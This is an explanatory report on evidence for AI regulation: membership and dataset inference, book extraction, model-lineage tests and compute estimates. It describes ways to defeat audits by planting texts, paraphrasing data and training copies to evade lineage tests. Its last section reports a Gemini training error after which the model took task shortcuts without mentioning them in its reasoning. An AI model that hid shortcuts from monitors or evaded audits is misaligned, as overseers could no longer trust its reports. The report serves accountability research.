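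Real collections rarely come with a perfectly matched set of unused texts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even posts from the same blogs differed enough in topic to cause many false positives, and proposed generating the comparison texts with a language model. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried this on collections about the size of the test sets used to compare models, and got the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases. The test mostly detected the difference between human and synthetic text. That difference largely disappeared with much bigger collections, which gave the generator more to learn from. The method may therefore suit a newspaper's archive better than one author's essays.

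Dataset inference can also work through a service. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes a version that needs only a model's output text. At its strictest setting, this method produced no false positives on several open models, but it missed some collections, especially with smaller models. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables, such as bank or hospital records. They altered the tables in 20 ways and combined hundreds of weak signals from the models' answers. For the most revealing model, the test ranked a table from the training data as more likely to have been used than an unused one 99 per cent of the time, but the result depended heavily on the model.

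### Near-copies, paraphrases and planted texts

Even a twin model would not solve the problem that the web is full of near-copies. Hundreds of newspapers may print slightly different versions of the same agency report. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model on news articles and randomly chose which versions of each article to include. They set the test's false-positive rate at 1 per cent for articles with no near-copies in the training data. When the training data contained a near-copy but not the exact article, the test wrongly identified the article as training data 99.7 per cent of the time.

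Removing near-copies before training, as developers often do, did not fix the problem. When the researchers deleted texts that were at least 80 per cent alike and trained again, the less similar versions that remained still caused false positives in more than 90 per cent of cases, although the test's nominal rate was 5 per cent. But the test was very good at detecting that the model had seen some version of the article. A news agency could therefore use it to show that a model had learned from its reporting, while a newspaper that printed the same report could not use it to show that the developer had copied its website.

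Someone can also mislead a test on purpose. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, planted specially written texts in the data used to fine-tune a model. Some made it look as if the model had trained on texts that it hadn't, and others hid texts that it had trained on. One of the better tests normally scored a used text higher than an unused one about 65 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent of the time after the planting. Dataset inference also failed, missing a collection the model had trained on and wrongly flagging one it had not.

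Anyone who can edit a public web page could attempt this, including an author hoping to build a false case. But the researchers tested it only in fine-tuning, and it might be harder in pretraining, where planted texts make up a much smaller share of the data.

A developer can hide which texts it used by having another model paraphrase them before training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) found that paraphrasing made membership tests, which check whether a text was in the training data, unreliable, while the texts kept their meaning and value for training. Developers already train on large amounts of synthetic text for ordinary reasons, so paraphrased text would not look suspicious in itself.

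### Marker texts

Owners who act before they publish can get much stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe how a newspaper could add a random string to an article, perhaps in the web page's code, where readers will not see it. Suppose the newspaper draws the string at random from a list of 1,000 and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability a model assigns to each.

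If the model never trained on the article, the published string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 1 per cent chance of being among the top 10 and a 0.1 per cent chance of coming first. With N strings, accepting the top k gives a false positive rate of at most k/N. The newspaper knows this rate exactly, without retraining the model or finding comparison texts, because it drew the string at random.

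The calculation depends on the string being random and meaningless. If people began to quote it, the model could learn it from those quotations. The newspaper should also deposit the list with a notary before publication, so nobody could accuse it of choosing the winner afterwards.

A watermark spreads the marker through the whole text. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and slightly favours green ones when producing the text. A model trained on enough of this text will also use green words slightly more often than expected. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected the effect when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carried the watermark. This version can work through an ordinary service, since the tester only has to count green words in the model's answers.

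Markers cannot help with the billions of pages already online without them. A developer might also delete strange strings while cleaning its data, or remove a watermark by paraphrasing. If another website copied the article with its hidden string, a positive result would not show which site the developer had visited.

### Getting a model to repeat what it memorised

The most convincing evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. A tester gives the model a passage from a book and checks whether it continues with the text that follows. A tester who has the model's weights can also calculate the probability of that exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance, it would produce a particular 50-token continuation only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9^50). The probability is far smaller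 for ordinary text, so a high probability is a strong sign of memorisation.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this to 200 books and 14 downloadable models. They moved through each book in small steps, each time using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. The table shows how much of two novels lay within passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. All three models in the table were trained on Books3, a pirated collection that contains both novels.

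| Model | Novel | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| **Llama 1 65B** | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| **Llama 1 65B** | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Pythia 12B** | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
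| **Pythia 12B** | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that researchers recovered nearly all of it by prompting the model with the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". But most models had memorised very little of most books. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was one of the writers who sued Meta. His book was in the training data, but this test would have given him almost nothing to show a court.

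The researchers checked for false alarms with books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to their minimum probability of 0.1 per cent. They also tested Microsoft's Phi-4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. From one book, it could repeat only a few famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, which it had probably learned elsewhere. Finding only the famous lines of a book therefore does not show that the developer used the book itself.

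The method also worked on imported models whose developers had not disclosed their training data. The researchers could extract about 4 per cent of *The Alchemist* from DeepSeek V1 67B and about 6 per cent from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, compared with 49 per cent from Llama 3.1 70B. They concluded that both Chinese models had been trained on at least parts of some books that are also in Books3. The whole study took 394 days of computing on one graphics chip, or about four days on 100 chips, an amount of computing that a government laboratory could afford.

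Access to a model through its online service can also be enough to reveal some of its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers recovered two entire copyrighted books, the first Harry Potter novel and *1984*, almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 also produced passages from books, without any trick to get around their safeguards. It is up to the courts to decide whether a model that can do this is itself an unlawful copy.

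### How long a match has to be

A short match between a model's output and a text is weak evidence that the model trained on that text, because a good language model can guess common phrases. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages that an OLMo 2 model had trained on with similar ones that it had not. When the model had to produce only the next ten tokens, it reproduced the unseen passages 24 per cent as often as the seen ones, so nearly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was guessing.

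Researchers usually require matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a widely noticed paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for counting matches of five words. That paper reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books. Its prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which could have given away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the paper found some real matches hundreds of words long, but considers the headline figures invalid. Cooper wrote the critique after people involved in copyright lawsuits, or considering them, asked about using the paper as evidence.

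An inspector who has a model's weights and a proper comparison can detect memorisation that no user would ever see. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on with similar books that it had not. For some books, the model gave a 50-token continuation a probability of only about 10^-27, but even that was too high to be explained by good guessing. Nobody could get the model to produce such a passage by asking repeatedly, so an inspector who could only query it through an API would miss the memorisation.

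### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a foreign developer declares that it used no books by a country's authors. If its model recites several pages of a little-known novel by one of them, officials have good evidence that the declaration is false. The declaration may still be false if they test a thousand novels and extract nothing, because models memorise only some of what they train on. For example, testers could extract less than 0.5% of a Harry Potter novel from Pythia, which was trained on it.

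A low score in membership or dataset inference may mean that the developer did not use a text, or that the text appeared only once in training and had too little effect on the model to detect. Officials can therefore use a positive result to challenge a training summary that omits an important source, but they cannot use negative results to confirm that a summary is complete. To show that it did not train on a text, a developer would need evidence from the training itself, such as reliable records or a cryptographic proof of which data it used.

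As in the Anthropic case, no test result shows whether the developer obtained a text lawfully. A publisher could plant a different marker in each edition or licensed copy, which might reveal the version that reached the model, but not who copied it or whether the developer had permission. That information is in contracts, download logs and emails, and a positive test can give officials a reason to demand them.

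## Finding out whether a model was derived from another

A company can download a Chinese model, train it a little further, rename it and sell it as its own. Some members of the US Congress want to keep such models out of government, but a ban works only if officials can find out which models were derived from Chinese ones.

### A ban that covers a model's descendants

Congress began by banning particular developers. Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 restricts the AI that the Defense Department may use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The ban covers AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year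 2026, Section 1532*).

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) summarises it as requiring the Defense Department to prohibit buying, deploying or using models associated with DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), Moonshot AI, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi. The prohibition would also cover derivative models, defined as those whose weights, parameters or training outputs are substantially derived from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory).

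Section 1651 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) is still a proposal. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent the bill to the full chamber on 15 June. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its own version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee. On 4 December, Faisal (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders might release a final text within days. That text could keep, change or drop section 1651.

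A separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would apply to the whole federal government. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced it on 1 October 2026. It would bar agencies from using or buying models developed by "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software that relies on those models. An American company that built an accounting program on a restricted model could lose its government customers. Agencies would also have to remove covered applications they already use, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

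These bans are process rules, because a derived model would be illegal to buy even if it behaved exactly like a permitted one. Supporters can argue that a model may inherit faults that ordinary tests miss, as the student model inherited its teacher's preference for owls. But to enforce the bans, officials need evidence of a model's ancestry as well as its behaviour.

### Comparing the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each of a model's weights only slightly. An inspector who has both models' weights can therefore look for signs that one was derived from the other by calculating how strongly the corresponding weights are correlated.

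If the weights of two separately trained models behaved like independent random numbers, the correlation between them would typically be about 1/√n, where n is the number of weights. For models with a billion weights, that is about 0.00003. A lightly fine-tuned copy would have a correlation close to 1 with the original. Real weights are not purely random, but the difference between these two correlations is usually so large that this hardly matters.

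A dishonest developer can disguise a copy by reordering the units inside the model's layers and making matching changes elsewhere. The model still gives the same answers, but a number-by-number comparison with the original fails. Better tests compare features that this reordering doesn't change. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists several. One, REEF, compares the activations in two models' middle layers. Another compares how the weights are distributed in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other.

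Many of the listed Chinese companies publish their models' weights. If a developer sells its model only as a service, the weights are harder to get, although a government buyer could require them in the contract. Comparing weights also fails to detect most distillation. A student model can learn from a teacher's answers while starting from its own random weights, so its weights need not resemble the teacher's.

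### A test that uses the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that does not need the suspect model's weights. The test relies on language models retaining text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training, a pattern that copies inherit. The title compares this to a palimpsest, a parchment that has been written on again after its earlier writing was erased.

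Suppose Alice trained the original model and suspects that Bob's model is a copy. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run. Alice then takes these steps:

1. She draws a random sample of her training texts and notes when her model processed each one.
2. She finds the probability that Bob's model gives to each text.
3. She divides it by the probability from an unrelated reference model, as the stronger membership tests do.
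4. She ranks the texts by this ratio, and also by their place in her training order, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings.

In symbols, the statistic is ρ(log(μ_B(xᵢ)/μ₀(xᵢ)), tᵢ). Here μ_B(xᵢ) and μ₀(xᵢ) are the probabilities that Bob's model and the reference model assign to a text xᵢ, tᵢ is the text's place in the order, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation.

Developers normally shuffle their training data. If Bob's model is independent, its preferences cannot depend on the order of Alice's shuffled data, so the correlation should be about zero, even if Bob trained on the same texts in a different order. Alice can therefore calculate a p-value, the probability of getting a correlation at least this high if Bob's model is independent. She doesn't need to find comparison texts, which is difficult in membership inference.

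The correlation is usually only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With n texts, a correlation of ρ lies about ρ√n standard deviations above zero. A p-value of one in 100 million requires about 5.6 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.1, this takes about 3,100 texts, or 200,000 tokens at 64 tokens per text. A correlation of 0.01 requires 100 times as many, or about 20 million tokens. Using a reference model cut the number of queries roughly tenfold.

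Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 models that other people had derived from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. They used 100,000 tokens for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. For all but six models, the p-value was around one in 100 million or lower. The test failed most clearly on three small Pythia models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the changes that hid their origin had also damaged them.

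Extensive further training weakened the signal but did not always remove it. The researchers tested the data order from one stage of an OLMo model's training, after which the model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens. They still got a p-value below one in 10,000, but needed 256 million tokens of queries. The test also worked when they could see only the suspect model's text and had to estimate the probabilities from it, so it could be used on a commercial service.

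It also exposed a probable error in the official documentation for a widely used Pythia model. The model is documented as having been trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but its preferences matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Training records can therefore be wrong even when the developer is open and has no obvious reason to mislead.

The main obstacle is that the method requires Alice's training data and their order. A developer trying to prove that someone copied its model has this information, but the Defense Department would need to get it from Alibaba or Moonshot to prove that an American product was derived from their models. The researchers suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles, but a company on a list of banned suppliers has little reason to help enforce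 the ban.

### Tests that compare the answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a method that avoids this obstacle. An inspector needs the original model's weights but can test the suspect model by asking it multiple-choice questions. Correct answers are weak evidence of derivation, since all good models give them, so the method looks for mistakes that both models make.

Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from a public test and keeps 40. On each of these, the original model confidently chooses the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and unrelated models rarely choose that answer. The inspector gives the suspected model the 40 questions, again with the options in several orders, and counts how often it chooses the original's wrong answers.

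In one example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B that had been further trained to follow instructions gave the same answer as the original to 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a separately trained model, matched the original on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. Alibaba also made Qwen3-1.7B, so section 1651 would cover it too. The test checks for descent from a particular model, so officials would have to compare a suspect with every major model from each listed company.

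Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly linked 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. The best of four older methods identified 19.4 per cent of the related pairs. Part of that difference came from the format of the questions. When the researchers used the same plain format for every model, an older method identified 81.6 per cent and Stemma identified 89.8 per cent. Checking a suspect model took 38 seconds. The researchers assumed that nobody would try to evade the test. A developer who knew where the questions came from could train a copy to answer them differently, so an inspector would do better with private questions.

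A 1 per cent false-positive rate is also less reassuring when there are many possible ancestors. Suppose the listed companies have published 100 models and an inspector compares each with a product derived from none of them. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100).

Qiu and colleagues address this problem by testing all the candidates together. They give the suspect and every candidate the same prompts and measure how much their answers differ. If one candidate is closer to the suspect than chance would explain, they move it into a "provenance set" and test the rest again, until no remaining candidate is that close. With enough prompts, the set contains all of the suspect's true ancestors at a chosen confidence level, such as 95 per cent.

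The researchers tested this on 455 small models, each with at most 3 billion weights, using 100,000 prompts. When a model had two ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96 per cent of cases and had 2.1 members on average. Older methods that judged each candidate separately made more false matches as the number of candidates grew.

The guarantee is about the risk of missing an ancestor, but in a dispute the accused company cares more about the risk of a false match. The guarantee also covers only the candidates the inspector thought to include. Qiu and colleagues propose treating a high p-value as evidence that a model is not a copy, but a high p-value means only that the test found no significant link.

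Both methods infer descent from similar behaviour, which can have other causes. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for enforcement, and recommend considering it alongside licences, development records and other technical evidence.

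| Test | Needed from the original | Needed from the suspect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparison of weights** | Weights | Weights | Misses models that learned only from the original's answers |
| **Training order** (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Training data in order | Token probabilities, or many text answers | Few developers publish the data |
| **Stemma** (Zhang and colleagues) | Weights | Answers to 40 questions | A developer could train the copy to avoid detection |
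| **Provenance set** (Qiu and colleagues) | Answers to many prompts | Answers to the same prompts | The true ancestor must be among the candidates |

For a product suspected of being a fine-tuned copy, Stemma or a provenance set could be an easy first check. If either showed a match, the Defense Department could demand the weights and compare them directly, which would give much stronger evidence.

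### Derived models inside American companies

An inspector can use these tests only after finding a model to test. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. They reported in November 2026 that such models were already widely used across the economy, but that much of this use was hard to track.

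The committees compared the problem with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. Engineers can find a radio on a mobile phone mast, but a model can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed and built into other products that do not disclose its origin. The committees concluded that tracing these derivatives is far harder than locating equipment, and that replacing them can take months.

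The congressional committees' own methods show how hard it is to trace a model's origin. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also reviewed the companies' internal evaluations and received classified briefings. Committees can put considerable pressure on a well-known American company, but a procurement officer may not know which company to ask, because the seller of a finished product may have bought the model from a supplier that fine-tuned someone else's version.

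Many of these models also work out of sight, for example by summarising customer records or sorting support requests. An inspector may have no way to put 40 multiple-choice questions to a program that only assigns each request to a department. For such products, requiring suppliers to list the models inside them would be more useful than a better lineage test. Officials could then use the tests to check the lists.

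### Distilled models and the provider's logs

The evidence that tests can detect distillation is weaker. A fine-tuned model inherits the original's weights, but a distilled model may inherit only some of its behaviour, which a model can also pick up accidentally from AI-written text on the web. Stemma's evaluation included distilled models, but its 87.8 per cent success rate also covers fine-tuned, merged and quantised models, so it does not show how well the method detects distillation. Qiu and colleagues use a definition that names fine-tuning, quantisation and changes of architecture, but not distillation.

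Some traces of training data can survive distillation. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who secretly uses an online clinic's conversations between doctors and patients. The developer trains a teacher model on the conversations, then trains the released model on the teacher's outputs, using synthetic conversations as a decoy. Ordinary membership inference wrongly pointed to the decoy. But distinctive words from the clinic's data, such as "ChatDoctor" and "query", still appeared unusually often in the released model's answers. The paper's own test, which compares both wording and meaning, remained reliable after distillation.

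That experiment concerned the source of a specialised dataset, so the auditors knew which vocabulary to look for. The influence of one general-purpose model on another would probably be harder to recognise, because both cover a wide range of subjects and may have been trained on many of the same texts. A provider could make this easier by adding a statistical watermark to its model's answers, but it would have to do so before anyone copied them.

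Accusations of distillation have therefore relied largely on what the original provider saw on its own servers. In October 2026, Zhou reports, Anthropic alleged that customers had sent its Claude models large volumes of requests in industrial-scale campaigns to extract the models' abilities and reasoning, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, prevented older models from reading newer models' reasoning, and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. It said these measures had reduced extractable reasoning by 90 to 99 per cent, but had lost it some revenue and might disrupt honest customers.

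Anthropic put the false-positive rate of its detection system below 0.1 per cent. If that rate applies to accounts, and 1,000 of a provider's million customers are distilling its model, a system that caught all 1,000 could also flag up to 999 honest customers. Nearly half of the customers it flagged could therefore be innocent. An importing government that wanted to use a list of flagged customers as evidence would need to know how the provider had checked each case.

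Logs can show that an account asked for many worked solutions. To prove that a particular model is derived from Claude, an investigator must also find out who controlled the account, whether the answers went into a training set, and whether the developer used that set to train that model. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Proxies and false names are meant to hide who is asking, so investigators may need intelligence or bank records to link the accounts to a developer.

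The two committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted in this way, and that American firms were also helping to supply training data for Chinese models. They drew on their own inquiries and a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. Some of their evidence is classified, and Anthropic competes with the developers who would benefit from copying Claude. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge how much of a given Chinese model's ability came from distillation and how much from its developer's own work.

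Section 1651 concerns the opposite case, in which a model is distilled from a Chinese one. If an American company had used Moonshot's online service to generate training data, Moonshot would have the logs. But if the company had downloaded the weights and run the model on its own computers, Moonshot would have no logs of the kind that support the allegations against Chinese developers, and the Defense Department would depend on the American company's own records.

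### How much is "substantially"?

The term "substantially derived" is fairly clear for a fine-tuned or quantised copy of a listed model, because nearly everything in the new model comes from the old one. It is much less clear for a model that learned only a little from a listed model's answers.

Suppose an American developer trains a model from random weights on 10 trillion tokens. Of these, 20 billion are worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, written by Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model that the developer ran on its own computers. The developer used all the solutions in post-training, which took 25 billion tokens in total. Qwen wrote 0.2% of all the training tokens but 80% of the post-training tokens, so whether the new model is substantially derived from Qwen depends on what officials measure.

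| Measure | Qwen's contribution | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights copied** | None | No |
| **Share of all training tokens** | 0.2% | Probably not |
| **Share of post-training tokens** | 80% | Probably |
| **Effect on the model's abilities** | Unknown without another training run | Depends on the result |

The last measure comes closest to what most people would mean by "derived". The developer could repeat the post-training without Qwen's solutions and test both versions. A fall in the mathematics score from 80 to 50 per cent would suggest that the new model depended heavily on Qwen, while a fall to 79 would suggest that it depended on Qwen very little. But the developer would have to pay for the experiment, and officials would have to trust that it had tried equally hard with both versions.

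A limit on the share of tokens would be simpler, but a developer could get under it by adding cheap text to the first training run. The developer also may not know the true share, because it might buy solutions from a contractor that used Qwen without saying so, or download a public dataset that several models had written. Synthetic text is now so common that this could happen even to a careful company.

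No test described here could reliably identify Qwen's part in this example. Comparing the weights would show nothing, Alibaba is unlikely to supply its ordered training data, and nobody has shown that shared mistakes would reveal so little distillation. Congress could make the rule easier to enforce by covering every fine-tuned, merged or quantised version of a listed model, whatever the listed model's share, and setting a separate rule for generated data. Suppliers would then have to declare which models wrote their post-training data and keep the records, and they would face penalties for a false declaration. A former employee or a contractor's invoice could expose a false declaration even if testing the model could not.

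## Training compute and training conduct: what the weights do not show, and what records could

Regulators also ask developers how much computing power they used and how they carried out the training. A model's weights hold even less evidence about these questions than about its data or ancestry, so regulators have to rely mostly on records.

### Estimating compute from a model's size

The usual estimate of a training run's compute, in FLOP, is C = 6ND. N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses to process each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

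Many models use only some of their weights for any one token, so N can be much smaller than the total number of weights in the file. An inspector who has the file can work out both numbers from the model's design, but the file does not record D.

Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as the largest K2-Horizon model processed, takes 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it on 60 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The two runs would produce weights with different values, but the files would be the same size.

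An inspector can infer more from the file when a model is very large or very small. A model with 200 billion active parameters crosses the threshold after about 8 trillion tokens, so a recent model of that size has probably crossed it. A model with one billion would need nearly 1,700 trillion tokens, which is implausible. The 32-billion model crosses at about 52 trillion, and for models like it the inspector has to ask the developer.

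### Compute outside the first training run

When the EU was drafting the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the compute used to develop a model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for distillation, synthetic data and post-training, and current rules often don't count this compute.

Suppose a larger teacher model, with 400 billion active parameters, wrote 10 trillion of the 32-billion-parameter model's 15 trillion training tokens. Suppose also that in post-training, the smaller model wrote 5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and was trained on all of them. Writing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, and training on it takes about six.

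| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **First training run** | 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| **Post-training attempts** | (2 + 6) × 32 billion × 5 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| **Text written by the teacher** | 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Without the teacher's compute, the total is 4.2 × 10^24, so this model's legal status depends on whether the rule counts that compute. The finished file is the same size either way. The file also wouldn't show whether the developer trained separate expert models and merged them, as the K2 Team did, or discarded long stretches of training.

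A cloud provider can estimate compute another way, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of it, reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. If they ran at only 20 per cent, the total for the same period would be half that. The provider also needs to know which jobs belonged to which model.

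### How far off outside estimates can be

When a model is available only as a service, outsiders have to guess N as well as D. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes post-training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

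Anthropic had made a similar correction before. Willison (2025) quotes a writer who heard from the company that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, revised his guess about the Claude Opus 4 models in a comment on backslashN's post, in response to the new figures. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the formula. His new guess of 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives about 7 × 10^25, roughly a quarter as much. He was also unsure which number format Anthropic had used. Older chips do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same month can produce very different counts.

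An inspector can't tell from a good test score whether a model had a long training run with old methods or a shorter one with new methods. Longer training usually makes a model better, but so do improved methods. Nesov thinks that methods that became available in 2026 have about the same effect as tripling the compute.

Outsiders can't easily check the figure Anthropic has declared. The company may want to look efficient, but the low figure also supports a rule that would hurt it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants regulation to start at 10^25 FLOP and expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He said that laboratories usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, and that disclosing them has a downside for Anthropic.

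### Are thresholds a good proxy for risk?

McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks 10^25 is too low. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objects that it is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models and could burden smaller developers. If Anthropic's statement is right, most of its 2026 models used less than a tenth of that 10^27 figure. The largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26, as Nesov believes.

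Critics of thresholds also object more broadly that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Ansari (2026) reviews their arguments in *Beyond Training*. A developer can stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models or expanding a trained model. It can also let a model reason for longer or try many answers in use. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that does more computation on each question. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) call for the EU's AI Office to reconsider its thresholds because distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models are weakening the link between compute and risk. Their think tank, CERRE, received support for the project from Amazon, Microsoft and others.

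Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models shows that measuring only pretraining can be misleading. He compares their pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before post-training. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which normally indicates a stronger model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on how low loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Loss is not the same as compute, but a rule that counted only pretraining compute would also miss gains made after pretraining.

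The best defence of thresholds treats them as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that they should identify models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then determine what precautions a developer takes. Regulators would update the thresholds and add other measures. Compute is useful as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Ansari also considers thresholds useful but insufficient.

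A filter also has to leave officials with a manageable number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. That would be roughly three to nine models for each of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit.

Compute thresholds are less useful to an importing country. Its officials can test a foreign model once it arrives, but they have to take the compute figure on trust. They could still use a threshold if they added a second trigger, such as a high score on a cyberattack test. A developer that understated its compute would then still face scrutiny if its model scored high.

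### Mistakes in training

Two developers could use the same data and compute and still produce models that behave differently if one of them made a mistake in the rewards. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a mistake at Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts on tasks accidentally applied to the reasoning a model wrote before answering. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

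A foreign tester who read the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and might have concluded that the training had worked. The tester could have caught the hidden shortcuts by also checking the finished tasks, but would not have learned why the model's reasoning omitted them. Google knew about the penalty because it had the details of the run. Before it noticed the error, Google would have honestly but wrongly told a regulator that it did not penalise written reasoning.

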